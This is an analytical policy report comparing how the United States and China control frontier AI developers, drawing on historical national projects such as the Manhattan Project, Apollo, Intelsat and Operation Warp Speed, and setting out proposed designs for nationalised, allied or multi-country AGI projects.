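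In October Manus raised more than $500 million, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). The deal reportedly valued the company at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. By then the two co-founders had appeared at a company event in Singapore, so the limits on their travel had apparently ended.

The state stopped a foreign takeover of Manus and, for a few months, restricted where two of its founders could travel. The state took no shares in the company, and the founders still run it and serve customers abroad. The October draft would require an export licence to pass control of listed technology to a foreign owner, which would make it easier for Beijing to stop similar deals. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would still apply to companies that move to another country.

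Travel limits may also apply to ordinary researchers. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding some employees' passports. It is unclear whether officials demanded this or the company did it as a precaution. Such limits can keep a researcher's knowledge from rivals or foreign governments, but they don't determine what the researcher works on. They could also backfire if young founders decide to leave before they have built anything Beijing wants to keep.

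### Do the developers work for the military?

The Cairo Review claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

There is some evidence that Chinese AI companies supply the military. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but most of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies from outside the traditional defence industry. A firm linked to iFlytek was among the most successful. The American government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist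 in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied.

There is also plenty of evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself.

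Using a model does not require working with its developer, though. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a military laboratory can adapt them without telling the company. Chinese military researchers did this with Meta's open model Llama to build an intelligence tool called ChatBIT, and their use of it did not show that Meta worked for the Chinese army. An American official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence work, but the US government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the claim.

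A narrower version of the Cairo Review's claim is easier to defend, since no public source describes a leading Chinese laboratory working as closely with the military as Anthropic did when it installed Claude in classified American systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because the most sensitive contracts would never appear in public tenders. Past behaviour is also a weak guide to what Chinese developers would do if asked. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek publicly refusing a military request and then suing the defence ministry, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

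### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

Chinese leaders use the language of national mobilisation. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that China should develop AI through its "new whole-nation system", which means gathering government, companies and universities behind a national priority. One could argue that China's approach already amounts to a national project, because the funds, computing programmes and licences all come from one state, which companies can hardly refuse.

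This argument uses "national project" too broadly, to mean little more than industrial policy. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, a project is national only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. There is no public evidence that Beijing decides when the leading companies start or stop training their models. It can acquire their open models by downloading them, but so can anyone else. The companies also duplicate one another's work, recruit one another's staff and compete for scarce chips, which a single project would exist largely to prevent.

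The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists, so its use in official texts does not settle whether the state is racing to build AGI. The Politburo could have meant either when it called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023. The more detailed plans are clearer, because they give a central place to AI Plus, which sets targets for everyday use of AI. A government racing for AGI above all else would be unlikely to do that.

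Beijing has one openly declared AGI laboratory, the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that sets itself small tasks in a simulated home. Zhu doubts that large language models alone will lead to general intelligence, and the institute takes a different approach that needs less data. Its research is serious, but it doesn't lead in general-purpose models or direct the companies that do.

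The distribution of money and chips also suggests that China does not run a single national project. Alibaba has promised to spend far more on its own infrastructure than the national AI fund has to invest across the industry, and the country's chips are spread among competing companies and local governments. According to ChinaTalk, the largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. If Beijing had pooled the country's best chips to train one openly released model, its training run would probably have used many more operations.

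A secret project is harder to rule out. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, five times the largest known Chinese run, would take about 30,000 H100-class chips 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. A state could hide that many chips in one or two ordinary-looking data centres. A sustained effort to match the American companies would be much harder to hide, because it would need far more chips, many experimental runs and hundreds of the country's best researchers. Some of those researchers would stop publishing or leave well-known companies, and their colleagues would notice.

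The October export rules are also weak evidence that the state does not run the leading companies' training. ChinaTalk thinks the ministries introduced registration partly to collect information before deciding what to license. Officials who already ran the training would have less need to ask the companies for that information, though one ministry may not know what another is doing. Overall, an open national project almost certainly does not exist, and a secret one large enough to lead the field seems unlikely. A smaller military or intelligence programme is quite plausible, perhaps one that starts from the companies' published model weights.

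### Why Beijing might prefer to steer

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason to seize a company because it has many ways to get much of what it wants without owning it. Seizure could also drive away researchers, as it could in the United States, and leave a laboratory working for its supervisors rather than its customers. Extra computing power from the state might not make up for these problems.

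The essay names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One laboratory or model becomes indispensable while its owners resist official guidance, especially on military or security matters.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or unrest that officials cannot contain.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
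4. American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control over computing because leading laboratories rely on foreign data centres, cloud services or investors in ways it finds unacceptable.

Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over computing power and direct instructions to come before any formal seizure.

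The export draft is the first test of this prediction, since it appeared four months after the essay. By then Mythos had brought the American threshold closer, and China responded with tighter licensing, as predicted. The Manus case also fits, although the order to undo the sale came before the essay. Foreign ownership had threatened to put a promising Chinese company out of Beijing's reach, and officials reversed the sale without taking the shares. But neither case was a real crisis. A leading developer refusing a direct order in wartime would be a much harder test, and Beijing has never faced such a test in AI.

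According to the essay, China's main risk is that the state will gradually direct its companies too much. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips is a small example, since officials delayed a good company with an instruction meant to strengthen the country. The US government runs almost the opposite risk, because it leaves developers alone until something goes wrong and then improvises.

### The two countries compared

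The table compares the leading developers in each country at the end of 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Private shareholders, with control often in the hands of founders; a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI | Mostly founders and private shareholders; state bodies hold minority stakes in some companies and a special management share in a ByteDance subsidiary |
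| **Funding** | Investors, customers and parent companies; federal money goes mainly to scientific research and government purchases | Investors, customers and parent companies, with more help from state investors, city funds and subsidised computing |
| **Release authority** | The company, after a review that is voluntary on paper; officials halted access to Fable 5 with an export-control letter | The company, once it has registered a service for the Chinese public; officials can refuse or demand changes |
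| **Access to weights** | The leading companies mostly keep their best weights private; officials can test models but have no general right to a copy | Many companies publish their weights, so the state can use them like anyone else; ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and draft rules would require licences to export the most advanced weights |

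## What do earlier national projects and partnerships show?

Neither country has an open national project to build frontier AI, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other technologies. The table compares eight earlier efforts. All are famous and most succeeded, so they probably make such projects look more reliable than they are. The GDP shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The other shares are rough calculations from GDP at the time.

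| Project | Goal | Cost and share of GDP | Who owned the facilities? | Who did the work? | Who kept the results? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $2.2 billion; 0.4% at its peak | The US government | Companies and universities under contract | The US government | A civilian commission took over |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Landing Americans on the moon | $19.4 billion; 0.4% at its peak | NASA and its contractors | Mostly contractors | NASA, which published much of the science | With the sixth landing, in 1972; NASA had cancelled three more missions in 1970 |
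| Comsat and Intelsat, 1962–2001 | A global satellite network | Comsat raised $200 million; about 0.03%, once | Member countries jointly | Comsat managed, contractors built | The members | Privatisation |
| SEMATECH, 1987–96 | Better American chip-making | About $200 million a year, half of it federal; 0.003% | The consortium | Its staff and engineers on loan from members | Member companies | It gave up federal money and carried on |
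| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | The human DNA sequence | $2.7 billion at 1991 prices; about 0.003% a year | Universities and research institutes | The same institutions | Everyone | It finished two years early |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million doses of Covid vaccine by January 2021 | About $18 billion; just under 0.1% | Mostly companies | Companies | Companies kept most patents, the state got doses | The Biden administration absorbed it |
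| Two Bombs, One Satellite, 1955–70 | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | 10.7 billion yuan for the atomic bomb alone; just under 1% a year | The Chinese state | State institutes and factories | The Chinese state | It met its goals |
| Big Fund, since 2014 | A Chinese chip industry | 687 billion yuan of capital in three rounds; about 0.04% a year in the first | The companies it invests in | Those companies | Those companies | Still running |

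### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb cost about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. Sources disagree on its share of GDP. Stine puts it at 0.4% in the peak year, but *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives about 0.05%. Stine's figure is supported by the project's accounts, which show spending of $939 million in 1944, when American GDP was a little over $220 billion.

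Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, at $1.19 billion by the end of 1945. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), but Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand at most. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of the construction workers at the Hanford plutonium site leaving each month, so Wellerstein estimates that it took roughly 485,000 people in all to make the wartime bombs.

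Writers on research management usually credit the Manhattan Project's success to its trying several methods at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how, by 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate the uranium needed for a bomb, three of which the project eventually used. Managers also pursued a plutonium bomb and skipped pilot plants to save time. They expected to choose one separation method, but late in the war they found that each worked best at a different stage of enrichment, so they connected them in sequence.

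Trying several methods was expensive. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Trying several methods also didn't guarantee that the project would find the best one. The American team gave up on centrifuges, which small groups got working after the war. Ord says centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives.

Political commitment may have mattered even more, since only a government willing to spend enormous sums could pay for so many factories. All five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war. For its first three years, the American project was under a badly run committee whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Over the next three years, the Americans spent more than a hundred times as much as they had in the first three.

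The government owned the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but DuPont, a chemicals company, designed, built and operated them, and insisted on complete control of the work. The contract covered DuPont's costs plus a fee of only one dollar, because the company feared being accused of war profiteering again. The government got all the patents. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company began asking for a replacement in September 1945 and refused to stay beyond October 1946, despite a plea from the secretary of war.

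### Apollo

Adjusted for inflation, Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but the spending was spread over 14 years. NASA owned its launch site and main research centres, but in 1965 its contractors employed about 377,000 people on NASA work, roughly ten times the agency's own staff.

In *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), the historian Stephen Johnson attributes much of the Apollo programme's success to systems management, a set of methods that NASA took largely from the air force's missile programmes. Before changing a part, an engineer had to work out how the change would affect the cost, the timetable and every connected part, and then get approval. This was tedious, but it let thousands of companies build pieces that fitted together. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal.

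Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with a much less successful project, federal research on energy technology after the oil crises of the 1970s. The energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years at 2008 prices, almost exactly as much as the other two combined, so money was not the main difference. The bomb and the moon landing each had a single goal and a single customer, the government. The energy programme was supposed to develop a variety of energy sources, make them commercially viable and protect the environment, and these goals often conflicted. Its products also had to attract private buyers, who lost interest in expensive alternatives when oil became cheap again.

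### Comsat and Intelsat

In 1962 the American government created Comsat, a private company, to set up a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Telephone companies and the general public each got half the shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to own the network. Comsat managed the network, and other companies competed to build the satellites.

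Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's quick start to an interim agreement among a small group of allies. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never drop below 50.5%, but major decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over some of its partners. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from Comsat.

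Intelsat's network covered every inhabited continent by 1969. AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, could probably have started sooner with satellites in lower orbits, but its network would mainly have served rich countries. Government involvement therefore changed which technology was adopted. Forethought also credits Intelsat with spreading American influence in developing countries. This is harder to establish because American films, music and television were spreading anyway.

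Intelsat lasted only as long as its members needed it. It lost its business to regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's political motive for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### American partnerships with industry

Fourteen American chip companies formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. The Pentagon's research agency contributed about $100 million a year and the members matched it. The companies first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but each was reluctant to share its most valuable knowledge with competitors. SEMATECH then concentrated on helping the American firms that supplied all of them with equipment, and evaluators generally credit this change for what the consortium achieved.

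American chip companies regained the lead in world sales by 1993. Japan's economic troubles and the success of Intel's processors also helped, so it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million. That could mean the companies had stopped duplicating one another's work, which would be a success for the consortium but would make the public subsidy harder to justify.

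The American government and its foreign partners began sequencing human DNA in 1990 through the Human Genome Project. In 1998 Craig Venter founded a private rival, Celera, and promised to finish within three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public budget. The public project sped up in response, and the two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000. Celera's price was less impressive than it looked, because the company used the public project's data, while the public project could not use Celera's.

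The public project's most important feature was a rule that its laboratories post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera sold access to its data and limited what customers could do with it. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with similar genes from the public project. She found 20–30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes, even though its restrictions lasted two years at most. The rivalry helped produce the genome sooner, but private control over part of it made that part less useful.

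Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, supported six candidates based on three technologies and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This avoided the usual delay of waiting for trial results before building a factory. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) gives the programme too much credit for producing RNA vaccines in a year. Scientists had spent decades on the underlying technology, and Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first, received no federal development money, only a promise to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. According to Congress's auditors, companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the programme's goal of 300 million.

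### China's bomb and its chip fund

In January 1955, China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union supplied training, designs and equipment, but withdrew its experts in 1960, during a famine in China that killed tens of millions of people. China nevertheless tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, estimates that the atomic bomb alone cost 10.7 billion yuan. As a share of GDP, China's annual spending was more than twice that of the United States in the Manhattan Project's most expensive year, and China, a far poorer country, kept it up for a decade. Accounts of the programme give much of the credit to a committee of 15 senior officials that Premier Zhou Enlai chaired from late 1962. It could order any ministry to hand over people or materials,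 and the first test followed within two years. The programme also depended on knowledge from abroad. Of the 23 scientists Beijing later honoured for their work on it, 21 had studied overseas.

Chinese officials often cite this history when they call for a "whole-nation" effort in AI or chips. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is a more recent test of state leadership, in an industry with thousands of products and private customers. It started in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state-owned companies and other investors, and raised larger rounds in 2019 and 2024.

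China had aimed to produce 40% of the chips it used by 2020. The market research firm IC Insights put the figure at about 16%, and Chinese-owned companies made about 6%, because foreign firms owned many of the factories. In 2022 investigators detained the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the firm that ran its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had received money from the fund and later went bankrupt. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

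Critics usually blame the fund's failures on the small group of insiders who chose the investments with little independent scrutiny. But SMIC, one of the companies it backed, made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone that surprised American officials in 2023. The fund could provide capital but had much more trouble finding customers for the companies it backed. American export controls may have contributed to SMIC's success, because they gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept local chips they had previously avoided.

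### Is AGI as clear a goal as a bomb or a moon landing?

A bomb test has a clear result, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. The Washington Examiner piece acknowledges this and suggests a more precise target, a tenfold speed-up of AI research, taken from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop. This is clearly better, but officials would still have to agree on how to measure the speed of research, and a system could meet the target while being unreliable at everything else the government wanted.

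In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model because it was public, civilian and useful to the wider economy. However, their version would pursue seven objectives, including education, energy supply, a national data system and diplomacy with China. These may all be worthwhile, but by Stine's criteria such a programme looks more like the disappointing energy research than like Apollo.

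A narrow goal can also be the wrong one. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the closest precedent for a national AI project, spent more than 50 billion yen between 1982 and 1992 on specialised computers for logical reasoning. It built working computers, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised machines, and AI later advanced through a different method.

The Manhattan Project dealt with this kind of uncertainty by pursuing several methods at once, and competing AI companies already do this without coordination. A merged project would have to preserve that variety deliberately. It might not need many teams, since Lenfle cites RAND Corporation economists who found little benefit beyond three or four parallel attempts. But they assumed that early studies were cheap compared with full development. With frontier models, an idea that works in a small experiment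 may fail in a large one, and large experiments are very expensive.

### Who already has the expertise?

In 1942 no company knew how to build a plutonium reactor, and DuPont's engineers thought the chances of regular production by 1945 were poor. Most of the relevant physicists worked at universities, so the government could bring them together without taking over any private business. The government had also developed much of the early satellite technology, and it owned every American rocket that could launch a satellite.

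Private companies now employ most of the leading AI researchers and, as Forethought notes, own nearly all the advanced chips. A government project would therefore have to hire these people away or work through the companies. This makes Warp Speed and SEMATECH better guides than the Manhattan Project. SEMATECH's experience suggests that competitors will cooperate much more readily on the supplies they all buy than on what gives each of them an advantage. For AI companies, that might mean joint work on chips, electricity or security, but not on training methods.

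DuPont is also a poor guide to how an AI company would behave as a contractor. It accepted a one-dollar fee and gave up the profits and patents from a sideline that it wanted to leave as soon as possible. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give up its main product, and its investors would expect much more in return.

### What would a large market change?

The government was the only customer for atomic bombs and moon landings. It could cut spending once it had what it wanted, and nobody had to sell the product. AI already has hundreds of millions of users, so a national project would have to decide whether to sell its models in competition with private companies, license them to those companies, or keep them for the state.

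Each choice has a precedent in the table. Intelsat sold its services and eventually lost much of its business to competitors. The genome project gave its results away, which helped later research, but giving away frontier weights would also help criminals and foreign armies. The Manhattan Project kept its results secret, which sacrificed little revenue while they had no commercial use, but would sacrifice a great deal with AI. Warp Speed avoided the problem by leaving the product with the companies. Its main tool was a guaranteed purchase, which would help developers less if they can already find plenty of customers.

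### Could a government keep it secret?

Officials hid the Manhattan Project's purpose from most of its workers. Congressional leaders approved its funding while knowing almost nothing about it, and Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of the project until Roosevelt died. Despite this secrecy, spies for the Soviet Union, the most important rival, obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy.

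Secrecy about the basic science had failed even earlier. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible and tried to stop his colleagues from publishing. A French team published anyway in March and April 1939, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on nuclear fission.

The basic science of AI is just as public. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Chessen and Martell argue that the spread of knowledge since then is irreversible and that trying to restrict it would mainly slow American research. They are probably right about the general methods, but a government could still try to protect the weights of a particular model and the newest training techniques, which would be much less to keep secret.

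Governments could also try to control physical inputs. By the end of the Second World War, Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore was too common for this to stop anyone for long. Advanced chips may be easier to control because only a few companies can make them, but controls can only delay a rival that is building its own chip industry.

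### Military technologies that stayed private

Governments have left most technologies with military uses in private hands. Armies depend on steel, electricity, computers and jet engines, but the American government mostly buys these from private companies. It doesn't need to take over the industries that make them, because the secrets usually lie in the last few steps of making a weapon. A stealth bomber contains a lot of ordinary metal and electronics, and the air force only has to protect the shape, coatings and software that make it hard to detect. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since the government directly oversees an unusually large part of their production.

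A government may take control of an industry and later give it back, as the United States did with radio. The US Navy took over commercial radio stations when the country entered the First World War in 1917, and the government returned them in 1920. By then the navy had encouraged General Electric to create RCA, a private company that bought the American business of the British-controlled Marconi company. The government wanted to keep such an important technology out of foreign control, and it did so without owning RCA.

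AI will probably follow the usual pattern if a general model becomes dangerous only once an army adds secret data, weapons and trained staff. The state could then protect those additions and buy the model like any other product. The pattern is less reassuring if the model is nearly a finished weapon by itself. Frontier models still seem to need such additions to be dangerous when used for planning supplies or analysing satellite pictures, but they are closer to weapons when used for hacking, because someone who steals the weights of a model as capable as Mythos needs little more than computing power to start using it.

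## What designs have been proposed for a national or joint project?

Proposals for more public control of frontier AI range from taking over the developers to giving the public a small share of their profits. The table compares nine designs, some of which exist only as a few sentences in a speech or an essay.

| Design | Who would own it? | Who would pay? | Who would make the main decisions? | What would happen to today's developers? |
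|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led project | The state, or companies working to its orders | Mainly Congress | The government | They would merge their frontier work |
| National contract programme | Companies | Congress | The government would set the goal and companies would do the research | They would become contractors |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Officials or a public board | The state would buy or seize them |
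| Warp Speed-style partnership | Companies | The state and companies | The state would choose which companies to support | They would keep their products |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | Governments and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | They would join as partners |
| Multi-country project | Member countries and other investors | Member countries and other investors | Countries, by weighted vote | They would work for the project under contract |
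| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Investors | Companies, within the host government's rules | They would carry on, or merge into one |
| Public fund with 5% | Existing owners and the fund | Companies, by giving up shares | Companies | They would carry on |
| Public fund with 50% | Existing owners and the fund, half each | Companies, through a tax paid in shares | Boards that include government directors | They would carry on, with the state as the largest owner |

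### A project that the government leads

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that a state-led effort would start by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI could do the work of an AI researcher by then, and that no government would leave such a technology to start-ups. He expected the leading laboratories to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might still have private owners, and compared their position to that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which build what the Pentagon orders.

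Aschenbrenner's main reasons were security and command. He didn't believe that a start-up could protect its weights from Chinese spies, or that a company's chief executive should control an AI far more capable than any human. He largely accepted that governments are slow and often bad at developing technology, and said he would normally leave an industry to private companies, but he thought superintelligence would be more like a weapon than a product. That comparison answers doubts about government competence only for security, where the state has real advantages, since the companies still have nearly all the research experience.

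In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at every mental task. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give its highest priority rating to the supplies these companies need, so the programme would get chips and electrical equipment ahead of other customers.

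The commission did not say who would decide when training starts and stops, so its programme might not count as government-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test. Its case for the programme depended on China racing towards the same goal, and there is still little public evidence of that. Supporters could reply that China might hide such a project and that the United States would need years to catch up. This is a good reason to watch China's data centres and researchers closely, but a weaker reason to commit hundreds of billions of dollars.

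Some company leaders have been open to a national project. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Futurism reports that he had long held this view but thought such a project unlikely on current trends. He didn't say who would own the project or what would happen to OpenAI, so he wasn't proposing a design.

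Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the industry risks a government takeover because voters and officials will not tolerate companies that threaten to eliminate office jobs while refusing to help the military. In June, according to Fortune (2026), he said he had spent six months warning other technology leaders about nationalisation. Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so Karp has an interest in persuading them to cooperate with the Pentagon, but he is probably right that large job losses would make a takeover more popular.

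### Should the state own the developers?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. Their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argues that commercial pressure has drawn both companies away from their founding promises, and that a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalisation in October 2026.

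Compensation is a serious problem for any such plan. Belfield estimates that the government would owe the leading companies trillions of dollars. A takeover could also damage the whole stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Schneier and Sanders's condition partly answers the cost objection, because the government would buy a company only after investors had lost interest and the price had fallen. However, such a company would probably be losing a lot of money, and taxpayers would then have to cover the losses every year. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November also makes the condition look less likely to be met soon, at least for that company.

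The R Street Institute rejects government ownership in any form, including small shareholdings. It argues that companies discover which ideas work by competing, whereas government ownership would leave officials to choose for them. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing politicians and less into improving their models. The institute also worries about free speech, because an administration with power over a chatbot's owner could press it to change what the chatbot tells people. It would rather the government taxed companies broadly and set rules that apply to everyone.

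R Street's best evidence is a recent case in which the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar share in OpenAI could let officials keep an unsuccessful data centre open, or interfere with the answers the company's models give about the president.

Its older examples are less convincing as arguments against public ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept American air fares high and new airlines out of the market, but it regulated the airlines and did not own them. The history of broadcasting licences is similar. These cases show that officials can protect established companies without owning shares in them, so they count just as much against badly designed regulation. A supporter of public ownership could also point out that a passive 5% shareholding gives officials much less scope to interfere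 than a licensing board has.

### A partnership with American companies

The Washington Examiner piece proposed an AI programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed. A programme that closely copied Warp Speed would support several developers at once, pay for capacity before anyone knew which model would succeed, and promise to buy the result. The companies would keep their models and could sell them to other customers.

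This design is probably the easiest to start because it requires no merger or change of owner. But leading AI companies already have investors and customers, so money may not be enough to make them accept the government's conditions. The government could also offer the kinds of help Belfield lists for his own partnership, including land, permits, reliable electricity and protection against foreign intelligence services. A company facing a wait of years for a grid connection might accept inspections or share a copy of its weights to get connected sooner.

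### Belfield's partnership with allies

Belfield proposes adding American allies to the partnership. It would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some members of the European Union, along with Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and their main suppliers. He thinks Chinese participation is neither possible nor desirable, because of the military uses of frontier AI and the risk of spying.

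Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads that project, companies in several allied countries make parts, and governments that contribute more get better access to the technology and the finished aircraft. Belfield compares the project's cost, about $400 billion excluding the cost of flying the planes, with that of a very large computing cluster. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

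The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order chips from the next generation, since companies have already bought the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster in the United States and trains a frontier model.
3. If the pilot works, the members pay for larger clusters.
4. Other frontier projects join, and chipmakers may have to give the partnership priority or even sell only to it.
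5. The members negotiate with rivals, using the partnership's records to show them what it is training.

American security agencies would guard the cluster. Members could use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy of the weights. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. Internet access would be safer because inspectors could not tell whether weights had been copied by examining the original file, as they can tell whether uranium is missing by weighing it.

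Allies would contribute money and advice, but the American government would make the final decisions. Belfield considered equal votes and a requirement for unanimity, and concluded that these rules could paralyse the project or let allies outvote the American government. Allies would influence the project through consultation and by threatening to leave.

Belfield argues that the United States needs its allies' resources, especially Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, even though it might keep more control by building the model alone. If the United States excluded its allies, they could slow its project down and start a rival one. He admits that the rival project would be a second-best option, partly because Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

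The allies' threat to leave seems strong before the partnership starts but much weaker afterwards, because they would already have spent their money on a cluster in America under American guard. They could still withhold the next generation of equipment, but this would take time to have an effect and would hurt their own companies. Allies that want lasting influence should therefore get it written into the first agreement.

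Belfield's argument about cost is also weaker now. In 2024 he thought that spending hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", and that trillion-dollar clusters might need public money. Four months later Stargate's backers announced a $500 billion plan without asking the American government for funding. If private investors keep paying, the United States has less reason to give allies influence in exchange for money, and the chip supply chain is a stronger reason to include them.

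### Forethought's treaty for a multi-country project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which member countries have real votes. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people at any level of skill. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Unlike Belfield, Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, to make it easier for China to join later.

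Member countries would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The resulting lead is supposed to let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Countries that didn't join but agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the models, a share of the equity and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

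Forethought divides the ownership as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States would have 52%, so no coalition could outvote it, and it could make most decisions alone because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, which include the basic aims that developers give a model, its deployment and any release of its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the agreement of at least five other founders and almost 15 more percentage points of the vote.

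This limit on American power could weaken because companies may buy equity but may not vote. If they bought the entire 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 68%. It could then reach two-thirds without any other country's votes, though the separate test of support among the founders would still apply. A treaty could prevent this by capping the American vote at 52%, however many shares companies buy.

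A bigger worry is that the United States might ignore the votes once it has AGI on its territory. Forethought tries to prevent this with physical controls. Only half the data centres would be in America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These controls are much stronger than a written promise, but they might also allow one frightened or badly governed member to stop the whole project.

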